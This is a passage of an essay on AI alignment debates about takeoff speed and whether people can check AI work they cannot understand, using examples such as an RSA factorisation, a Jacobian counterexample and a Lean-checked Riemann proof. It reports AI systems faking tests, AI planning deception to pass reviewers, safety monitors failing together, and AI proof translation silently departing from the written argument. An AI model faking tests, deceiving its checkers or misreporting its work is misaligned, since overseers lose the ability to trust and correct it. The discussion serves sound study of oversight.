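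The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, applies similar reasoning to alignment research. It says an AI able to make real progress on alignment would already be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive" (quoted in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*). Christiano rejects the idea that everything depends on one decisive act. He argues that aligned systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating risks convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile system would need in order to grow explosively. He also thinks people can check research far more easily than they can produce it, which Yudkowsky disputes. Comprehensible work in the early phase is worth a great deal if safety can come from many modest contributions, but much less if safety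 takes one contribution that nobody can follow.

### Whether methods that worked before would fail after

Several people discussing MIRI's document asked whether a few years with roughly human-level AI would change the outcome. One critic argued that they would, because such systems would make the danger obvious to many more people. Researchers could also study them to find out when misalignment appears, put them to work on alignment, and use them to guard stronger systems. This critic thought three such years would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another estimated a roughly 35 per cent chance that AI systems will not begin scheming until somewhat after they surpass top experts and that people will have enough time to hand alignment research over to them successfully.

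A defender of MIRI replied that each of the proposed ways out might work, but that they would probably fail together, so having many of them was less reassuring than it sounded. Yudkowsky went further and denied that gradual progress removes the central problem. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its owners can learn a lot from it while it is small, but once it is big enough to burn the city down, everything they learned has to hold for the big dragon, and they get no second attempt if it doesn't. This is true even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up.

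Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from that step, but saw no reason why the methods would *probably* fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who claims that safety methods will break has to say what about the new conditions would break them. He also pointed out that AI systems might start plotting against people at a very different level of ability from the one at which they could succeed. If the plotting starts much earlier, researchers can observe it and test their remedies in systems too weak to do serious harm. If it starts much later, highly capable systems that aren't plotting can help people prepare.

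Yudkowsky then gave a numerical illustration. Suppose two dozen things change between the stage where failures are survivable and the stage where they aren't. Attentive researchers notice early signs of twelve, and they foresee six more and deliberately create them in the laboratory. The other six are surprises, and if they cause a third of the safety methods to fail, everyone dies. One commenter questioned the last step, because safety methods can back each other up. If three independent monitors each had a one-in-three chance of failing, all three would fail together only about 4 per cent of the time. But the same surprise could easily defeat all three, especially if they were similar AI models trained in similar ways.

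*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, raises a different doubt about the two dozen changes. If 24 separate steps each have a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 29 per cent, and raising it to 90 per cent would require 99.6 per cent at every step. Multiplying this way would have wrongly suggested that image generators were hopeless, because getting hands, birds, colours and composition right were related problems that the same training solved together. A commenter replied that multiplying is correct if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. The commenter also suggested placing more confidence in a team that regularly anticipates problems while they are still harmless. If a team keeps discovering problems only after they occur, that is a reason to doubt it will prevent the next one, however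 well it fixes them.

Shlegeris noted that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted that models would learn to exploit flaws in how developers score them, years before this was a practical problem. Researchers can also partly rehearse later conditions, for instance by deliberately making the scoring worse and checking whether a model exploits it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who argues that people and their existing AI systems would align a slightly stronger system, then repeat the process with its help, so people would not have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. A reader of the piece countered with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because rubber seals in a booster had become too cold to hold back hot gas. Seals can fail suddenly even though their temperature changes gradually.

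The dragon story therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky wanted. It still shows that people will eventually have to trust a system that would kill them if they were wrong about it. A longer early phase doesn't change that, but it could leave fewer surprises for later, though only if people use the time to look for problems. They have little reason to look when a product is commercially successful.

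### How long the early phase might last

This question is usually called takeoff speed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) gives the classic definition as the time from AI that matches people in general to superintelligence, and suspects that most remaining disagreement about AI risk comes down to it. Christiano once proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff, but according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

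The "slow" scenario is slow only compared with faster ones. In the same 2022 reply, Christiano wrote that AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, with "a real chance that it's months".

A simple calculation with invented distances shows how strongly the length of the early phase depends on the rate of progress. Suppose the early phase covers *G* years' worth of progress at AI's historical rate, and progress now runs at *r* times that rate. If *r* stays constant, the phase lasts *G*/*r* years. If instead the rate doubles with each further year's worth of progress, because better AI speeds up AI research, the phase lasts (1 − 2<sup>−*G*</sup>)/(*r* ln 2) years.

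The table bases its starting rates on an estimate for one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

| Starting rate (historical = 1) | Three years' progress, constant rate | Three years' progress, rate keeps doubling | Six years' progress, rate keeps doubling |
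|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| 1.3 | 28 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 5 months | 6 months |

If AI progresses at a constant rate, crossing a human range twice as wide takes twice as long, so the width of the range matters a great deal. If the rate keeps doubling, crossing the wider range takes at most two months longer, because progress is so much faster in the second half. MIRI could then be wrong about the width of the range and still be roughly right about the time available.

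Counting months may understate how much alignment research can be done in a short phase, though. Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. If it sped up both equally, an eight-month phase would still contain three years' worth of alignment research at the old pace. But alignment research may speed up less, because someone has to judge whether a safety argument is sound, while a program can measure whether a new training method makes a model faster. People also take as long as ever to read the results, argue about them and agree on rules, and they would have only eight months to do it.

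Christiano's estimate has become much more alarming. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Christiano now expected very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wanted AI development to pause until alignment and security were much better. This is consistent with the 2022 argument, which concerned the order of developments and could hold even if they were only a few months apart.

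### The ordering in 2026

Two mathematical results from 2026 partly test Christiano's argument. OpenAI's readable disproof of Erdős's conjecture came in May. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how, in November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude as about 17 million lines of computer code, with no readable paper. This order fits the argument, but the results were only six months apart, and two results are weak evidence of a trend.

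Across fields, the periods of comprehensible and incomprehensible AI overlapped. While Claude was being used for the proof, it was also writing most of Anthropic's code, where its documented failures were things like faked tests. Predictions of two separate periods were therefore wrong, but Christiano claimed only that AI would transform the world well before it needed superhuman understanding of *much* of it. As far as anyone has reported, the acceleration at Anthropic came from familiar kinds of software and experiments, and would have happened without any unreadable mathematics. The evidence also fits the prediction in MIRI's document that weaker systems would show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills.

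The proof does not show how far AI had surpassed people in general, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months and repeatedly guided it with expert knowledge. A text can also be unreadable without containing ideas beyond human understanding. Alpöge guessed that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Formal proofs also differ from work in most other fields because a computer can check every step, so an AI system can try an enormous number of approaches and keep whatever passes.

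Forecasters disagree about how much this advantage matters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) extrapolates from AI's progress in fields with reliable checks to AI research itself. He concludes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect it to match the best AI researchers in 2027. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect progress in other fields to take longer usually think it depends on something outside the laboratories, such as data from those fields, and METR had no evidence about that.

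ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, puts a number on this disagreement by altering the forecasting model that Lifland and colleagues used. Researchers need to judge whether a good test score reflects anything of real value, and that judgement is hard to train because nobody can score it cheaply. If AI improves at it as fast as at easily checked research skills, the altered model predicts AI that beats top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. With improvement at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029.

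Those twenty months would lengthen the early phase and change its character. AI would exceed human comprehension first in fields like mathematics, where people can rely on automatic checks. The same systems would be weaker at judging what an impressive result is worth, which is also where people would find them hardest to check.

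## When an answer can be checked without being understood

The number 8051 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, will find the first factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. A cleverer searcher might notice that 8051 is 90<sup>2</sup> − 7<sup>2</sup>, which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), but the person checking doesn't need to know that trick.

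The gap between finding an answer and checking it grows quickly with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. RSA, a widely used method of encryption, depends on this. An RSA key includes the product of two large primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages encrypted with that key.

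In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number, which has 270 decimal digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 years of computing time on graphics chips. The factorization was the second record in 16 days, although Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach of conventional computers. Weis (2026) lists the two factors, which have 135 digits each, in *RSA-896*. Multiplying them by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. Anyone can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so the product should end in 391, as the challenge number does.

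People understand how this search worked because Claude adapted existing factoring software. But multiplying the factors would have confirmed the answer just as well if they had come from a method nobody could follow.

### Questions with certificates

A yes-or-no question belongs to a class that computer scientists call NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For the question "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 89?", the number 83 is a certificate. For "Does this sudoku have a solution?", a correctly completed grid is one. A certificate is equally valid whether someone found it by a lucky guess or through a deep theory.

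The definition doesn't guarantee that a "no" answer can be checked easily. To show that a large sudoku has no solution, someone may have to rule out an enormous number of grids, and they may have no short way to convince anyone else that they did. Many safety questions are lopsided in the same way. An input that lets an attacker break into a program is good evidence that the program has a security hole, but there is usually no comparably simple evidence that it has none.

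P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. Researchers had regarded this as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks P versus NP still needs new methods, as reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

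### The Jacobian counterexample

Factoring the RSA number took a lot of computing but no new mathematics. A result from July 2026, which mathematicians had failed to find for decades, is almost as easy to check as that factorization.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn three numbers into three other numbers using only addition and multiplication. Such a rule is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero at a given point, the rule is reversible among inputs close to that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule is reversible everywhere.

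Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the later Riemann proof, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable. It was short enough for a single social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Given *x*, *y* and *z*, the rule produces:

- (1 + *xy*)<sup>3</sup>*z* + *y*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3*xy*)
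- 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so according to the conjecture no two inputs should share an output. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone comfortable with fractions can confirm this. For the second input, for example, the last line comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is zero. Checking the determinant takes more algebra but no new ideas. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the whole result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and extended it to every higher number of dimensions. The two-dimensional case remains open.

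In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" and said the formula looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way. The determinant could have contained more than a thousand terms involving *x*, *y* and *z*, but they all cancel. The rule has far fewer adjustable coefficients than that, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

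For a short time, people could be certain that the counterexample worked without being able to say why. Mathematicians soon found most of the explanation, and Tao published a version of it within about a day. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three inputs share an output. The rule is still reversible near each of these pairs, because a small change to a pair cannot turn its linear factor into one of the other two. The pairs form a five-dimensional space, which has to be cut down to three dimensions while keeping these properties. Tao could verify by calculation that one way of cutting it works, but he had no completely satisfying geometric explanation.

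The check was this easy because the conjecture was false, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible rule. No list of cases that fit the claim could have proved it. For a proof, the certificate can be a version written for a computer to check, though it may be extremely long.

### Whether checking is easier in general

Christiano makes the much broader claim, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that checking is "much, much easier" than producing in virtually every field of research and development. He was responding to Yudkowsky's view that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. He gives no examples there, but engineers can test a new computer chip far more easily than they can design one, and a mediocre scientist can often recognise an important idea that they couldn't have had themselves. *Asymmetry of verification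 and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly tell whether it is working.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the same principle to finding faults. People miss many of the bugs in a large body of code, but if a second AI system points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. Similarly, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood showed where it failed, and other mathematicians could then confirm the error. Proposals for overseeing AI through debate rely on faults being easier to confirm than to find. But a team that has confirmed and fixed a hundred reported bugs still hasn't shown that there are no more.

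Yudkowsky thinks checking fails for the outputs that matter most, such as a plan strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. People couldn't learn what such a plan would do by inspecting it, because it would rest on facts they don't know and its effects would depend on a world they only partly understand. An AI system that understood its situation could also choose a plan because it would look good to the people checking it. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can guarantee they would detect deception even by a human adversary as intelligent as themselves.

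The Jacobian counterexample shows that people can check an answer they could not have found, even if the system that found it used ideas they lack. But the counterexample concerns polynomials, and its truth does not depend on what happens in the world. Nobody can confirm a plan to secure the world by arithmetic, because such a plan is a prediction about machines, governments and people.

I think the best reply to Yudkowsky is that an overseer can reject anything too hard to check. Defenders of checking make this argument in several forms.

 

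For instance, researchers could ask for a tool that detects hidden behaviour in models, and test it on models in which they had planted such behaviour. They could reject any proposal that came without a test of this kind, though some of the rejected proposals might have been the most useful. Whether enough would remain depends on whether safety can come from many modest contributions or needs one decisive act, which is the disagreement discussed earlier.

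### The buyer's problem

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is wrong even about everyday purchases. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers things in his house that he has bought, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen might give him a sore neck, and he could take a long time to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't fully understand what they want or which details matter.

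Several commenters replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim from Christiano's, which is that checking is *easier* than producing, not that it is easy. A buyer who misses a flaw in a refrigerator would do much worse trying to build a refrigerator. Another commenter could tell that a water bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder ground pepper without knowing how to make either. One commenter objected that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy, and thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

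These replies show why people gain so much from buying things instead of making them. They are less reassuring about safety, where the overseer needs to know how often a serious fault gets through, and being worse at building the system doesn't help the overseer find that out. Wentworth tells the commenters that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't easily verify it. His examples include whether a system is planning to deceive people and whether its idea of a human being matches theirs in unfamiliar situations. One commenter suggested that researchers could at least catch simpler kinds of deception and treat them as a warning to stop and change the training. Despite his pessimism, Wentworth thinks there is a significant probability that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI.

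Wentworth has also argued that NP is a misleading guide to how hard checking is in general, because it contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

The RSA number is a more practical example. Whoever made it only had to multiply two primes. Until September 2026, nobody could confirm from the number alone that it was the product of exactly two primes, but anyone who has the primes can now do so quickly. The overseer's best response is therefore to demand evidence along with the answer, and to refuse programs or numbers that come without it. That works when suitable evidence exists, but Wentworth doubts that it does for something like choosing a refrigerator. Even if an AI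 system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator best served his long-term values, he wouldn't know whether the proof described his values correctly.

### Where checking fails

The refrigerator is hard to check because nobody has stated exactly what the buyer wants. Software has the same problem. Wentworth imagines receiving a large piece of code from a contractor and trying to prove that it does what he wants. He would first have to write down what he wants in a precise language, which in practice can take as much work as writing the code. A vague request is easier to write, but a bad answer can satisfy every word of it.

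Checking also fails when the consequences come too late. By then people may have acted on the answer many times, and even the consequences don't always show who was right. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers who build it do their part correctly. If it fails, the worker who made one backup connector may never learn whether the connector caused the failure, because finding out would be an expensive project of its own.

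Missing knowledge matters less when people can safely try something out. Yudkowsky's medieval observer could not have judged the plans for an air conditioner, but could have felt the cold air from a working one. But even a successful trial covers only what the observer thinks to measure. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and the machines cooled well. Chemists did not realise until the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

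Checking is least reliable when the author wants the checker to be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer catches 95 per cent of faulty designs. A faulty design from an honest author then has a 5 per cent chance of getting through. A dishonest author who can predict the reviewer's reactions can prepare 100 faulty designs and submit one that will pass. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 would pass is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. The 95 per cent catch rate therefore doesn't describe the risk from a dishonest author.

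### Four tasks

These conditions affect some kinds of work much more than others.

| Task | Exact statement of what people want | When mistakes appear | Facts the checker may lack | Room for a dishonest author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Yes | At once | None that matter | None |
| Bridge design | Mostly | Days to decades | Unusual loads or ground conditions | Some |
| Drug | In part | Weeks to decades | Much of human biology | Considerable |
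| Economic reform | No | Years, if ever | How millions of people will respond | Very large |

People can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, which is just as easy if a hostile superintelligence found them. But this shows only that the factors are correct, not that anyone should have found them, which matters if they are the factors of somebody's encryption key.

Engineers can specify a bridge's span and loads, and a second team can repeat the calculations without trusting the first. Both teams can still miss an effect that nobody thought to include. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it began to sway sideways, and pedestrians made the swaying worse by adjusting their steps to it. The bridge closed after two days and reopened in 2002 with dampers. The engineers could diagnose and repair the fault because it appeared quickly and did not destroy the bridge.

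Drug trials can show whether a medicine works better than a placebo even if nobody knows how it works. They are much weaker evidence that it does no harm. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that treats 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cases. Some harms appear long after an ordinary trial would have ended. Doctors gave the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for decades before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. A dishonest developer could also choose which outcomes to measure, although regulators limit this by requiring companies to specify these outcomes in advance.

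An economic reform meets none of these conditions well. Suppose an AI system recommends replacing a country's income tax with a tax on land. Economists can check the arithmetic and study places that have tried something similar, and the government can run a pilot in one region. But the pilot may not show how the reform would work nationally, because people and businesses can move into or out of a region more easily than a country. If a recession follows five years later, economists may never agree on how much the reform contributed. Even with perfect data, people who care most about growth and people who care most about equality could disagree about whether the reform had worked. A ministry might approve the plan because the same system had given excellent advice on bridges, but engineers could have caught many of the system's mistakes in that field.

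## Mathematical proofs that computers accept and people cannot read

Mathematicians can state some claims so exactly that a computer can check the proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of code to prove it, released on 20 November 2026 and written in Lean, the main language for formal proofs. According to Torres, written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish them.

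The Riemann Hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, restates it as a claim about primes. It says that the number of primes up to *n* stays within roughly √*n* of the number expected if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, while √*n* is 1,000. No amount of counting could show that the difference stays within that range for every *n*, and mathematicians had wanted a proof since 1859.

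### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a specification for a piece of code, and a proof is code that meets the specification. *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean* explains that a proof that something is true of every whole number *n* is a function that takes any *n* and returns a proof for that *n*.

In Lean, proving that a number is even requires supplying its half. A proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number is therefore a function that takes two numbers along with their halves and returns the sum of the halves. It must also return a proof that doubling this result gives the sum of the two original numbers. Lean checks that every step follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic. This guarantees that the function works for any two even numbers, so Lean doesn't need to test examples such as 4 and 10.

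In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as the trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Until recently, people had to translate written proofs into languages like Lean by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines. When formalising took so much work, people almost always began with an argument that somebody understood, but now the formal proof can come before anyone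 understands the argument.

### The four criteria

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and explained how it met all four criteria.

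The code has to state the right theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is meant to state that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. It looks right and it compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Alpöge didn't have to write a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one that specialists had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported that statement along with formal proofs of known theorems about the zeta function and related functions. A badly wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have made some of those proofs impossible.

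The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean can turn it into a complete raw proof without errors. Long proofs require a powerful computer to compile. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same raw file.

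Even then, the code might have redefined a term deep in its files and proved only a trivial statement labeled as the hypothesis. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves and found them to be the same.

The last criterion is that the proof must be valid rather than exploit a bug in the kernel. Four months earlier, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited such a bug, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. An independent checker called nanoda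 also accepted the disproof, because the version Kumar used had a different bug that its developers had just fixed.

Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant, took this as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an extra checker had caught an error the kernel missed, and compared such checkers to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura, who created Lean, pointed out that the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. I think both are right. A second checker makes an undetected error less likely, but it helps less when the same AI system can search both programs for weaknesses.

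Lean's developers responded with checkers whose soundness people can prove. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that a version of set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so a second program, con-ron, carries out the same checks in a different programming language. Both accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several other checkers.

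### What people had to understand

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. The code ends in five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version about a family of related functions. These theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they rest on no other unproved assumptions. Nanoda then found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results) that the theorems depend on.

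*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading 2,000 lines a day, like the reviewers in the earlier invented example, would need about 35 years of working days to read it.

Claude also helped check its own work. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, many people compiled the code, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks. Breitner also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

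People therefore had to understand very little of the mathematics to know that the hypothesis is true. They had to know what Mathlib's short statement means, including its definition of the zeta function, and why the checkers are trustworthy. They could do this without knowing what a theta lift is, although the proof depends on chains of about √*x* of them, where *x* can be arbitrarily large.

### Making the proof readable

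On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results, from most to least "digested". Alpöge had worked on all three with heavy use of AI, and all had Lean proofs. The first two show that, in equations for fluid motion, a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time even without an outside force.

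| Result | What people could read on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Singularity in the Euler equations, for a fluid without friction | A proof written for people |
| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, for a fluid with friction | A technically readable paper with a clear strategy, which still needed proper writing up |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

A computer can check all three in the same way, so its result doesn't indicate how well people understand them. Tao expected that mathematicians would need some time to understand the Riemann proof, but noted that they could at least ask its human author for help. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics that Claude had used, and so could offer only partial help.

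Readers quickly worked out the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three steps. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to *x* stay below *x*<sup>1/2+9ε</sup>, where ε can be as small as one likes. This limit holds for every *x* from *Y* to *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>, for certain arbitrarily large values of *Y*. The second step shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would affect the sums in a way that this limit rules out. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs any zero on the left of the line with one on the right, to show that there are none on the left either.

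The last two steps use familiar methods, and the guide's makers checked them separately by assuming the first step. Nearly all the difficulty is in that first step. Rubinstein has been writing an account of the whole argument for readers of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. Readers can see from it what the proof has to establish, but they would have to read the Lean code to understand much of why the proof works.

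On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter Lean proof, also made with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. By 26 November, Rubinstein had found that it passed every check, including six kernels. The team also released a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one, presumably because a proof is easier to follow when its steps are spelled out. Someone who reads 2,000 lines a day could finish it in 150 days but might still be unable to explain the proof.

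Mathematicians may have to do this kind of work more often. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim credit for a theorem before writing it up in a way people can understand. Once a formal proof has secured the credit, anyone who wants an explanation may have to produce it themselves.

### When the written argument is a different one

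An AI system can also supply a readable argument along with its Lean code, but checking the code doesn't necessarily check the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, so someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original was sound.

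They then compared the two versions of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force. In one place, the paper claims that controlling four extra derivatives of a function (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on) is enough for a certain estimate, but the closest Lean theorem requires five. In another, the paper and the code use different arguments and reach different bounds on a quantity involving the fluid's pressure. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But the reasoning in the paper, which is the version people would read, remains unchecked.

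Mismatches like these arise naturally from the way AI systems translate proofs. The system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to get the code accepted, and the procedure does not require it to report the change. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like Rice's theorem, this does not settle whether people can check a particular paper. Bastounis and colleagues found their own examples by comparing the documents closely, with help from ChatGPT.

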